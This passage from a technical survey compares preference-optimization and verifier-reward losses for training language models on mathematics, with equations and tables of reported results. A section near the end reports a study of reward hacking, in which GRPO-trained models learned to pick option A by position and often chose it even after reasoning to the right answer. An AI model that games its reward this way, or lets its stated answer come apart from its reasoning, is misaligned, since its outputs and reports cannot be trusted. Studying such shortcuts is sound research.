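$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big)$$

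DPOP's penalty is zero as long as the chosen solution is at least as probable as it was under the reference model, and the loss is then the same as ordinary DPO. Below that level, the loss pushes the chosen solution's probability up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one's down. Only the SFT term raises chosen responses unconditionally, although Im and colleagues describe both DPOP and the SFT term that way.

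Cal-DPO, also from 2024, gives each solution its own target by adding two squared penalties to a preference loss:

$$\Big(\Delta_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\Delta_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With a beta of 0.1, Cal-DPO trains the chosen solution to gain 5 in log-probability and the rejected one to lose 5, as in case B. IPO sets a target only for the difference between the two changes. Cal-DPO's target is sometimes impossible to meet, because a short solution that starts at a log-probability of −3 can gain at most 3.

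Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the chosen side alone and reduce the weight of the rejected side by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-f\,\Delta_l)\big)$$

This holds nothing fixed. It only makes a fall in the rejected solution's probability a less profitable way to lower the loss.

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, drop the comparison and treat the pair as two separate yes-or-no questions:

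$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_l)$$

The first term improves only if the correct solution becomes more probable than it was under the reference model. The second improves only if the wrong solution becomes less probable than it was under that model. This loss is called SPoT-BCE, where BCE stands for binary cross-entropy.

The penalty that Im and colleagues use to hold the pair's combined probability in place is

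$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the probability of a typical token in the response. If the rejected response falls, the chosen one has to rise to keep the sum constant.

The table applies each formula to the two cases, for solutions of 200 tokens and a beta of 0.1.

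| Loss | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, α = 1 | 0.438 | 0.388 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 1.701 | 0.313 |
| Cal-DPO, added penalties only | 200 | 0 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 0.356 | 0.327 |
| SPoT-BCE | 1.175 | 0.948 |
| Combined-probability penalty only, λ = 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0000 |

Every alternative to DPO gives case B a lower loss. The difference is slight for DPO-Shift and the likelihood term, but very large for Cal-DPO unless developers scale down its penalties.

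### The test on Llama-2-70B-chat

The best-known evidence for anchoring is the GSM8K experiment in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, which started from Llama-2-70B-chat. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every training problem, and an answer matcher sorted them into correct and incorrect. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so every problem had a chosen solution. They then formed ten pairs per problem, or 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The model from the previous round served as the reference. After trying several values, the researchers set alpha to 1 and beta to 0.1.

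For the first round they also trained the same starting model in other ways:

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO on the pairs | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| The same, round 2 | 78.0 |
| The same, round 3 | 81.1 |
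| The same, round 4 | 81.6 |

On the same pairs, adding the SFT term to DPO raised the gain by 11.3 points, from 6.2 to 17.5. SFT on the chosen solutions alone gained 9.6 points, so the combined gain was slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

The log-probabilities may explain why the SFT and DPO terms complement each other. Under SFT, the rejected solutions became more probable along with the chosen ones, and the gap between them stayed small. Correct and incorrect solutions from the same model share much of their wording, so training on the correct ones also makes the incorrect ones more probable. Under DPO, the gap grew, but the chosen solutions became less probable. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

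Plain DPO improved the model by 6.2 points while the chosen solutions lost probability, so likelihood displacement does not have to lower accuracy, even in mathematics. In the run that began with SFT, the probability of the chosen solutions fell further. SFT had just raised that probability, so it had further to fall. Accuracy ended at 60.3%, compared with 65.2% after SFT on the chosen solutions alone, so DPO apparently undid about half of the gain from SFT.

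The later rounds helped because their pairs were new. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with new pairs reached 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds added only 3.1 and 0.5 points. Every round used the same problems. In the last two, the researchers sampled at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, because they hoped to still find enough mistakes.

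Better formatting is unlikely to account for most of the improvement, because the starting score was already close to the 56.8% Meta reported for the base model with eight worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 32 samples, also rose from 70.7% to 88.7%. It would have risen little if training had only made the model give its most common answer more often. The same training method raised accuracy on MATH from 12.5% to 20.8% and on the harder ARC questions from 77.8% to 86.7%.

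### How hard the anchor pushes

The size of the effect is surprising, because the likelihood term is weak at first. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO gradient gives the chosen solution's log-probability a weight of $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, where $m$ is the margin. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of zero, this weight is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The likelihood term's weight is $\alpha/|y_w|$, which is only $1/200=0.005$ for a 200-token solution with $\alpha=1$. It stays constant during training, while the DPO weight falls as the margin grows.

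| Margin | DPO weight on the chosen solution | Anchor weight | Overlap the loss can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.005 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.0269 | 0.005 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.0119 | 0.005 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 8.47 |

The anchor's gradient overtakes DPO's when $0.1\,(1-\sigma(m))=0.005$, which gives $m=\ln 19$, or about 2.9. By then the chosen solution has gained about 29 in log-probability relative to the rejected one.

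The last column shows how such a small term can still decide the direction of travel. Under DPO alone, the chosen solution falls whenever the overlap of the gradients, $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle/\|g_w\|^2$, exceeds 1. With the anchor, the chosen solution falls only if the overlap exceeds

$$1+\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\,\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))}$$

At the start of training, this limit is 1.10, so the chosen solution in a pair with an overlap of 1.05 would lose probability under DPO alone but gain it with the anchor. For pairs with more overlap, the anchor stops the fall only later, when the margin is larger. If two 200-token solutions had the same gradients as the example with one hidden number, where the overlap was 3, the probability of the chosen solution would keep falling until the margin reached about 3.7.

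These weights also depend on the answer's length and on whether the anchor is divided by it, so "DPO plus SFT" can refer to very different training in two papers. With the division, the anchor's weight exceeds DPO's once the margin passes $\ln(\beta|y_w|/\alpha-1)$. For a 20-token answer, the two weights are equal at the first step. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the margin would have to reach 6.9, so a setting that worked for short GSM8K solutions may do almost nothing for a model that reasons at length. Without the division, the anchor's weight is 1, which is 20 times DPO's at the start, and the training is mostly SFT with a small contribution from the preference loss.

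### A lighter push on the rejected solution

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor $f$ below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen response's log-probability after one step of this loss differs from its value after a DPO step by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. DPO-Shift leaves the chosen response more likely than DPO does when this inner product is positive, as it was for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they tested with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Their theorem also predicts that the margin between the two responses grows more slowly than under DPO, which they found for 81.7% of pairs.

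A factor $f$ near 1 cannot keep the chosen response's probability from falling when the pair has a large overlap. In the example with one hidden number, the chosen token's rate of change becomes $0.25-0.75f$, which is positive only if $f$ is below one third. Yang and colleagues tried nothing below 0.5 and recommend values close to 1, because the model ranks pairs less accurately as $f$ falls. When they tried 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

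In their results, DPO-Shift raised the probability of chosen responses but did not consistently improve chat performance. On chosen responses that the models had not seen, a typical token had a probability of about 5% after DPO and 22% after DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95. On MT-Bench, a chat test that a judge model scores out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.44 with the same factor and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen2-7B scored the same with both methods. Over all 16 settings they tried, DPO-Shift beat DPO seven times with Llama and three times with Qwen. They ran no mathematics or code test, and tasks with one correct answer may benefit more.

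### Corrected solutions from a teacher

All these losses need a correct solution whose probability they can keep high, and a model that never solves a problem cannot provide one. Lin and Han get correct solutions by correcting the model's mistakes, a method they call proximal on-policy distillation. Qwen3-8B first answers a mathematics problem with its long reasoning mode switched off. If the answer is wrong, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrects the faulty steps and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. The wrong solution is then used as the rejected response and the corrected one as the chosen response. In one pair, Qwen counted the rectangles in a 4-by-4 array of dots as if there were five lines in each direction and got 100. The corrected solution used four lines and got 36.

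A repaired solution is discarded if its final answer is still wrong or if more than 60% of its text differs from the original. The corrected text is not strictly on-policy, since another model wrote part of it, but Qwen assigns it fairly high probability, which affects the result. With 2,000 pairs, training raised the average on six mathematics tests from 46.8% to 49.0% when the chosen solutions were repairs, but lowered it to 44.1% when Gemini wrote them from scratch.

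The next table compares loss functions on about 4,000 pairs. SFT and "Reward-SFT" used only the corrected solutions. Reward-SFT is the first half of SPoT-BCE, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)$. Connect4 tests whether a model can find winning moves in a board game, and IFEval tests whether it follows explicit instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Six mathematics tests | Connect4 | IFEval |
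|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

DPO left math performance unchanged, while SPoT-BCE raised it by 4.7 points using the same pairs. Late in DPO training, the probability of the chosen solutions stopped rising and that of the rejected solutions fell steeply. Lin and Han conclude that relative ranking is the wrong objective for questions with a definite answer.

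Their best loss makes that conclusion harder to accept. SPoT-BCO subtracts a threshold $\delta$ from both rewards, where $\delta$ is a running average of the rewards of all chosen and rejected solutions:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-\beta\Delta_l)$$

If every solution lost the same amount of probability, the threshold would fall by the same amount, and the loss would be unchanged once the average had caught up. For a pair whose average reward equals $\delta$, the formula reduces to $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, which depends only on the margin, so cases A and B of the clips problem both have a loss of 0.948. The loss that did best on mathematics therefore does not reliably keep absolute probability high. It does keep pushing for longer than DPO as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, it pushes such a pair about 11 times as hard, which may account for some of its advantage.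 In Lin and Han's run, the chosen solutions gained probability, and gained more than under SPoT-BCE, so the run did not test whether this lack of protection matters.

Their explanation of why SFT harmed instruction-following is also uncertain. They credit the reference model in the other losses with preventing this harm, because it weakens the push on a solution whose probability has already risen a lot. But they trained the SFT models at five times the learning rate of SPoT, and a higher rate alone can cause forgetting. The jump on Connect4 also needs caution, because Reward-SFT tripled the model's score on the game while making it worse at mathematics. That would be odd if the game score measured reasoning. One possible explanation is that the answers became easier to extract.

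### Choosing less similar pairs

Developers can leave the DPO loss as it is and remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues did this with the CHES score, which measures how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair. They trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance.

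Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests instead of raising it, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, refusal rates rose, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added an SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

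The filter may be less useful in mathematics. Most of the pairs it removed contained two refusals or two compliant answers. The equivalent in mathematics is a pair of two correct or two incorrect solutions. Pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one already rules these out, though the two solutions still share many steps. Discarding 85% to 95% of pairs would also leave few for hard problems, where correct solutions are scarce. None of these studies tested the filter on mathematics or code.

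A rule that keeps only dissimilar pairs would also have removed the corrected solutions, which turned out to be useful. Lin and Han made the two solutions in each pair as similar as possible, and enforcing this more strictly with the 60% limit on changes raised the mathematics average from 50.2% to 52.1% with 4,000 pairs. The loss may explain part of the conflict, since SPoT's loss rewards the correct solution independently of the incorrect one and DPO's does not. But even plain DPO did not harm mathematics performance when trained on these near-identical pairs.

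### Smaller gains in direct comparisons

The 11.3-point benefit of the likelihood term has not carried over well to other settings. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using correct solutions from a larger reasoning model as the chosen responses. SFT raised accuracy from 36.3% to 44.3%, and DPO then lowered it to 35.4%. Adding the likelihood term to DPO helped only modestly. For Llama-3.2-1B, SFT raised accuracy from 5.1% to 50.5%, and DPO then lowered it by less than a point.

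Their own remedy, stable preference optimization (SPO), did better, with 49.3% for Qwen and 54.4% for Llama. It combines the DPO loss with a penalty for straying from the best SFT loss the model could reach, and with a third term:

$$\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\|g_l\|-\|g_w\|\big)$$

This term penalises a larger gradient for the rejected solution than for the chosen one, which is the condition that makes displacement possible. But changing its strength made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the SFT part of the loss. SPO also used a learning rate more than three times that of the DPO baseline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

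SPoT's lead also narrows when the competing method has an anchor. Lin and Han compared SPoT with DPO plus an SFT term on Qwen3-8B. SPoT led by 1.4 points on AIME 2024, 0.4 on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on AMC 2023, but the last two gaps are smaller than the variation they report between sampling runs. Its lead was clearer on IFEval, at 84.1% against 81.5%. SPoT's scores in this comparison match its run on 2,000 pairs, not its stronger run on 4,000.

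Li's controlled comparison on GSM8K could not confirm DPOP's lead over plain DPO either.

On chat pairs, anchors can remove much of the improvement that preference training is meant to produce. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback with several loss functions. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, followed by the average change in points on seven multiple-choice tests.

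| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7, −2.8 | 21.7, −3.3 | 9.0, −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1, +3.9 | 4.1, +0.5 | 2.7, −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2, +0.8 | 15.9, +1.4 | 4.4, +1.3 |
| DPO with the combined-probability penalty | 25.5, −1.0 | 25.0, +3.0 | 9.9, +0.7 |

DPOP protected the multiple-choice scores of all three models, but none of them became appreciably better at chat. Its multiple-choice figures also come from the best setting for each model, which biases them upward. The SFT term improved Mistral's scores on both measures and lowered OLMo's on both. Llama's chat score collapsed, and the trained model ranked only 38% of unseen UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The SFT term was evidently so strong that it overrode the preferences. The chosen responses in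 UltraFeedback come from a mixture of other models, many of them older than Llama-3.1, so imitating them may also have made Llama's writing worse.

The combined-probability penalty has the best balance in this table, though it remains untested on written mathematics.

### What an anchor leaves free

An anchor keeps the probability of the chosen solutions in the training pairs from falling, but accuracy can still drop if other correct solutions become less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen solution a probability of 0.20 and other correct solutions a combined 0.30, for an accuracy of 50%. If training raises the chosen solution to 0.25 but lowers the others to 0.10, accuracy drops to 35%, even though the likelihood term has improved and DPOP's penalty is still zero.

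In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jian and colleagues saw DPO shift probability to a response outside the training pairs. They asked the model for the product of 11 and 12 and collected five correct and five incorrect responses, leaving out its most probable response. DPO made the correct responses more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, as intended, but the omitted response also gained probability. If that response is wrong, training can make the model's most common mistake more likely even though every correct solution in the data has gained probability.

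Applying the likelihood term to many different correct solutions for each problem reduces this risk. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used ten pairs per problem and replaced them every round, so the term covered a fair sample of the correct solutions the model could write. If a dataset has only one textbook solution per problem, the term covers only that solution, which the model might never write itself.

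The anchoring term does not directly protect tasks that are missing from its data. In Yuan's study, routing accuracy collapsed despite an anchoring term whose data included no routing answers. To protect such a task, developers would have to add examples of it to the anchoring data, much as the InstructGPT researchers did with pretraining text.

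## Rewarding answers that a checker confirms

An anchoring term protects only the correct solutions in the training data. In reinforcement learning with a verifier reward, the model writes its own answers during training, a verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the update makes right answers more likely, so the method does not need a fixed list of solutions.

### The total probability of correct answers

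If the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward on a problem is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The expected reward is the total probability of every answer the verifier accepts, in any wording, so it equals the model's chance of solving the problem when it samples an answer. The DPO loss, by contrast, can improve while that chance falls.

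It therefore rises in the earlier example where the chosen solution lost probability to another correct one, and falls in the example where an anchor protected the chosen solution but not the other correct ones.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as in the InstructGPT objective. The best policy then has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, and the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 99.6%. The penalty weakens the guarantee slightly, because the penalised objective can also improve when the model moves closer to the reference model but loses some accuracy.

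### How GRPO works

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all correct answers, so developers estimate from samples how to raise the total. GRPO does this in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
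4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The two correct answers receive a total upward push of 3.46, equal to the total downward push on the six wrong ones.

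Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO with such rewards is a kind of preference optimization between a group of correct answers and a group of wrong ones. But GRPO also limits each update. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and stops pushing once the ratio passes a bound. With a typical bound of 20%, GRPO stops pushing up the probability of a token in a correct answer once that batch has raised it by 20%.

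Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) left out the division in *Olmo 3* for this reason. The table compares the two versions for a group of eight.

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | If correct, no division | If wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
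| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides no signal, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups and sampled new problems until each batch was full.

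### Fresh answers and stale ones

GRPO penalises wrong answers, as DPO does, so it could in principle cause the same squeezing and displacement. Sampling from the current model limits this. If each answer had its own logit $s_y$, the slope of the expected reward would be

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_y}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-p\big)$$

where $p$ is the current chance of a correct answer. With $p=0.25$, a wrong answer that the model writes 40% of the time gets a push of −0.10, and one that it writes once in 10,000 attempts gets −0.000025. The first DPO step at a beta of 0.1 gives the rejected answer a push of −0.05 in either case. A wrong answer that has become rare also stops turning up in the samples, whereas a fixed pair keeps pushing it down for as long as training continues.

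Fresh samples also show the model's current mistakes. In Jian and colleagues' multiplication example, on-policy sampling would have produced the omitted response almost at once, because it was the model's most probable response.

In practice, the answers rarely come from exactly the current model. Writing long answers takes far more computing time than updating the model, so developers often run the two in parallel and train on answers from a slightly older version. Even with identical weights, the software that writes the answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the effect of delay by varying the number of updates between new sets of answers. GRPO's accuracy in mathematics fell as this number rose from 8 to 128. A correction that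 reweights tokens by how much their probability has changed recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Their own method, GGPO, kept its accuracy. It gives each answer an adjusted reward,

$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

and its loss is zero when all the answers in a group have the same adjusted reward. For one correct and one wrong answer, this happens at a DPO margin of exactly 1, so the loss has the stopping point that DPO lacks. With a beta of 0.1, however, cases A and B of the clips problem both reach that margin, and the loss is zero in both. A verifier reward therefore does not protect a correct solution if the loss only compares it with one wrong answer. Larger groups help because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. If a group represents most of what the model writes, its correct and wrong answers cannot all become less likely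 together.

GGPO also depends on replacing the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. It averaged 46.6% on five mathematics benchmarks with replacement and 33.0% with a fixed reference.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng and colleagues tested whether GRPO makes correct answers more likely. For each problem, they sampled eight answers, kept the problem if some were right and some wrong, and made a single GRPO update from the original model. They then measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. With a 1.5B DeepSeek model on AIME problems, that average fell for a significant portion of the problems. With two small Qwen models on MATH, it often barely rose.

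Deng and colleagues use "lazy likelihood displacement" to mean either a small gain or a loss in the likelihood of correct answers, so the term is broader than the displacement Razin and colleagues found under DPO. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong answers, the likelihood of most correct answers rose much more, which suggests that this penalty is the main cause.

The condition for an actual loss is the same as for DPO. Let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers in a group. The pushes on the two sets are equal in total, so for a small step the correct answers lose probability on average if

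$$\langle\bar g_+,\bar g_-\rangle>\|\bar g_+\|^2$$

This could not happen if the group contained every answer the model might write, weighted by probability. Because probabilities add up to one, $p\,\bar g_++(1-p)\,\bar g_-=0$, so the two averages would point in opposite directions and their inner product could not be positive. But a group of eight is a small sample, and some of its wrong answers may closely resemble the correct ones. On-policy sampling therefore prevents displacement on average but not in every group.

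The answers marked wrong in the worst-affected groups fit this account. Some were almost right. In a problem about how many odd numbers less than 30 are prime, one answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO gives every token in that answer the same penalty, including the correct list of primes. Other answers had the right result in a format that the verifier rejected, so the update penalised correct solutions.

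Deng and colleagues adapted the theory behind the CHES score to predict which problems would be affected. For both models they tested, the 15 problems ranked highest by their score included 75% of the 15 problems with the smallest gains, compared with 26% and 32% for a random ranking.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), applies the same idea to single tokens. It compares the model's hidden state and prediction error at each token of a wrong answer with those in the correct answers, to estimate how much penalising the token would lower the probability of the correct answers. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, NTHR reduces or removes the penalty. In the primes example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high estimates. With NTHR, the correct answers gained more probability than under GRPO for all three models, and more than when the researchers reduced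 or removed the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests after training on MATH problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

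The benefit of NTHR is less certain than the averages suggest. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the AMC test 40, yet each counts as much in the average as a test with hundreds. With NTHR, the 3B model solved one more problem on AIME and five more on AMC, which more than accounts for its higher average. It did slightly worse on the three larger tests combined.

Removing the penalty on wrong answers altogether did not help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either. Its average accuracy was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. This small difference does not support the idea that raising the probability of sampled correct answers as fast as possible leads to the best accuracy.

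### Collapse in search agents

Displacement seems to do more damage when a model uses tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered factual questions by querying a search engine over Wikipedia, and their reward was based on the final answer.

Rewards rose through the first 120 or so steps, but the likelihood of correct responses hardly changed at first and declined steadily from about step 60. After about step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and training collapsed. A developer who watched only the reward would have had little warning. The researchers repeated the single-update test at different points in training and found that, between steps 120 and 140, correct responses lost probability on more than half of the questions.

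By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses in this task began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, so GRPO was penalising good queries along with bad conclusions. The documents also contain text that the model would not have written itself, and the model gave lower probabilities to whatever it wrote after reading them.

The remedy is an anchor much like DPOP's, except that the floor is each response's probability before the latest update:

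$$\lambda\sum_k\max\big(0,\;\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_k)-\log\pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of one of the model's turns. The penalty applies only to responses with a non-negative advantage, and only if the turn as a whole has lost probability. Without the penalty, training of the 3B Instruct model collapsed at around step 200. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a $\lambda$ of 0.2 prevented it.

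With the penalty, average accuracy over seven question-answering tests rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3B Instruct model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the 7B one. The starting figures are an earlier paper's results from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain comes from being able to train longer. Deng and colleagues report a relative gain of 45.2% for the 3B base model, but the averages they report, 31.2% and 44.0%, give a gain of 41%.

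This is better evidence that displacement causes harm than any of the DPO studies of mathematics provide, because penalizing falling probabilities prevented the failure. It is still not conclusive, since the penalty also limits large updates, which might prevent a gradient explosion whatever its cause.

### A correct reward that taught the wrong rule

A rising expected reward shows that a model gets more of its training problems right, but not how it does so. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026), Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar built a training set in which every reward was correct but a simple shortcut earned just as much. They turned 1,266 GSM8K problems into four-option multiple-choice questions with the right answer always at option A. A control set had the same questions with the options shuffled. They trained ten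 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on each set with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on the shuffled set. After training on the biased set, it scored about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and chose option A on 99% of the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy under the same reward, but the Llama result shows that size alone does not prevent the drop.

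Some of the models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. To measure this, Mishra and colleagues counted the answers in which the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, a judge model put the share at 66% after biased training and 6% after training on the shuffled set. A rule that compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer put it at only 19% after biased training. The two measures differ on the size of the effect, but both show a large increase. Besides losing ability or the answer format, a model can therefore lose points by learning to select its answer by position, even when its reasoning is sound and its answer is in a valid format.

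The habit of choosing A carried over to other subjects. On 50 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after training on the shuffled set. Another 200 steps on shuffled questions removed the habit from some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions.

The training schedule probably made the shortcut easier to learn. The models answered with only a letter in the first stage and gave the letter before the reasoning in the second. They reasoned before answering only in the last stage, and by then a model could already have learned to pick A without working out the answer.

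None of this favours preference pairs over verifier rewards, because pairs built from the same questions would always have A as the chosen answer, and SFT would have the same flaw. The experiment does show that the verifier objective guarantees only a higher total probability of accepted answers on the training problems.

### Preference training followed by verifier rewards

Developers can combine preference training with rewards from a verifier. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 base models first with SFT, then with a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over response length, and finally with reinforcement learning using verifier rewards. A judge model labelled the DPO preference pairs, which covered mathematics and code as well as chat.

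The table gives scores in percent after SFT, DPO and verifier rewards, in that order. HumanEval is pass@10, and AlpacaEval 2 is length-controlled.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
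| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

DPO raised five of the six mathematics scores. For the 8B model, it added 10.5 points on MATH, six times as much as the verifier stage that followed. DPO therefore does not always cause the losses that Meng and colleagues found after training on chat pairs, even when a judge supplies the labels. One likely reason for the difference is that Meng and colleagues tuned mainly for chat benchmarks, whereas Lambert and colleagues used MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval to guide their choice of data and training settings, so they would probably have rejected a recipe that harmed mathematics.

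The exception is the 405B model, which lost 3.5 points on MATH after DPO and gained 7.4 from verifier rewards. Ai2, the research institute behind Tülu 3, found that this model did better when the verifier stage used only MATH problems instead of a mixture. Verifier training can also need several attempts. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a 13B model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH after the first verifier stage than an earlier development version had. The developers added a second pass on GSM8K problems and a third on MATH problems, which raised both scores.

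Olmo 3 applied the same three stages to models that reason at length before they answer. Its preference pairs took the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, without a judge or verifier, on the assumption that the larger model usually reasons better. Scores again rose from SFT to DPO and from DPO to verifier rewards.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
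|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 → 76.8 |
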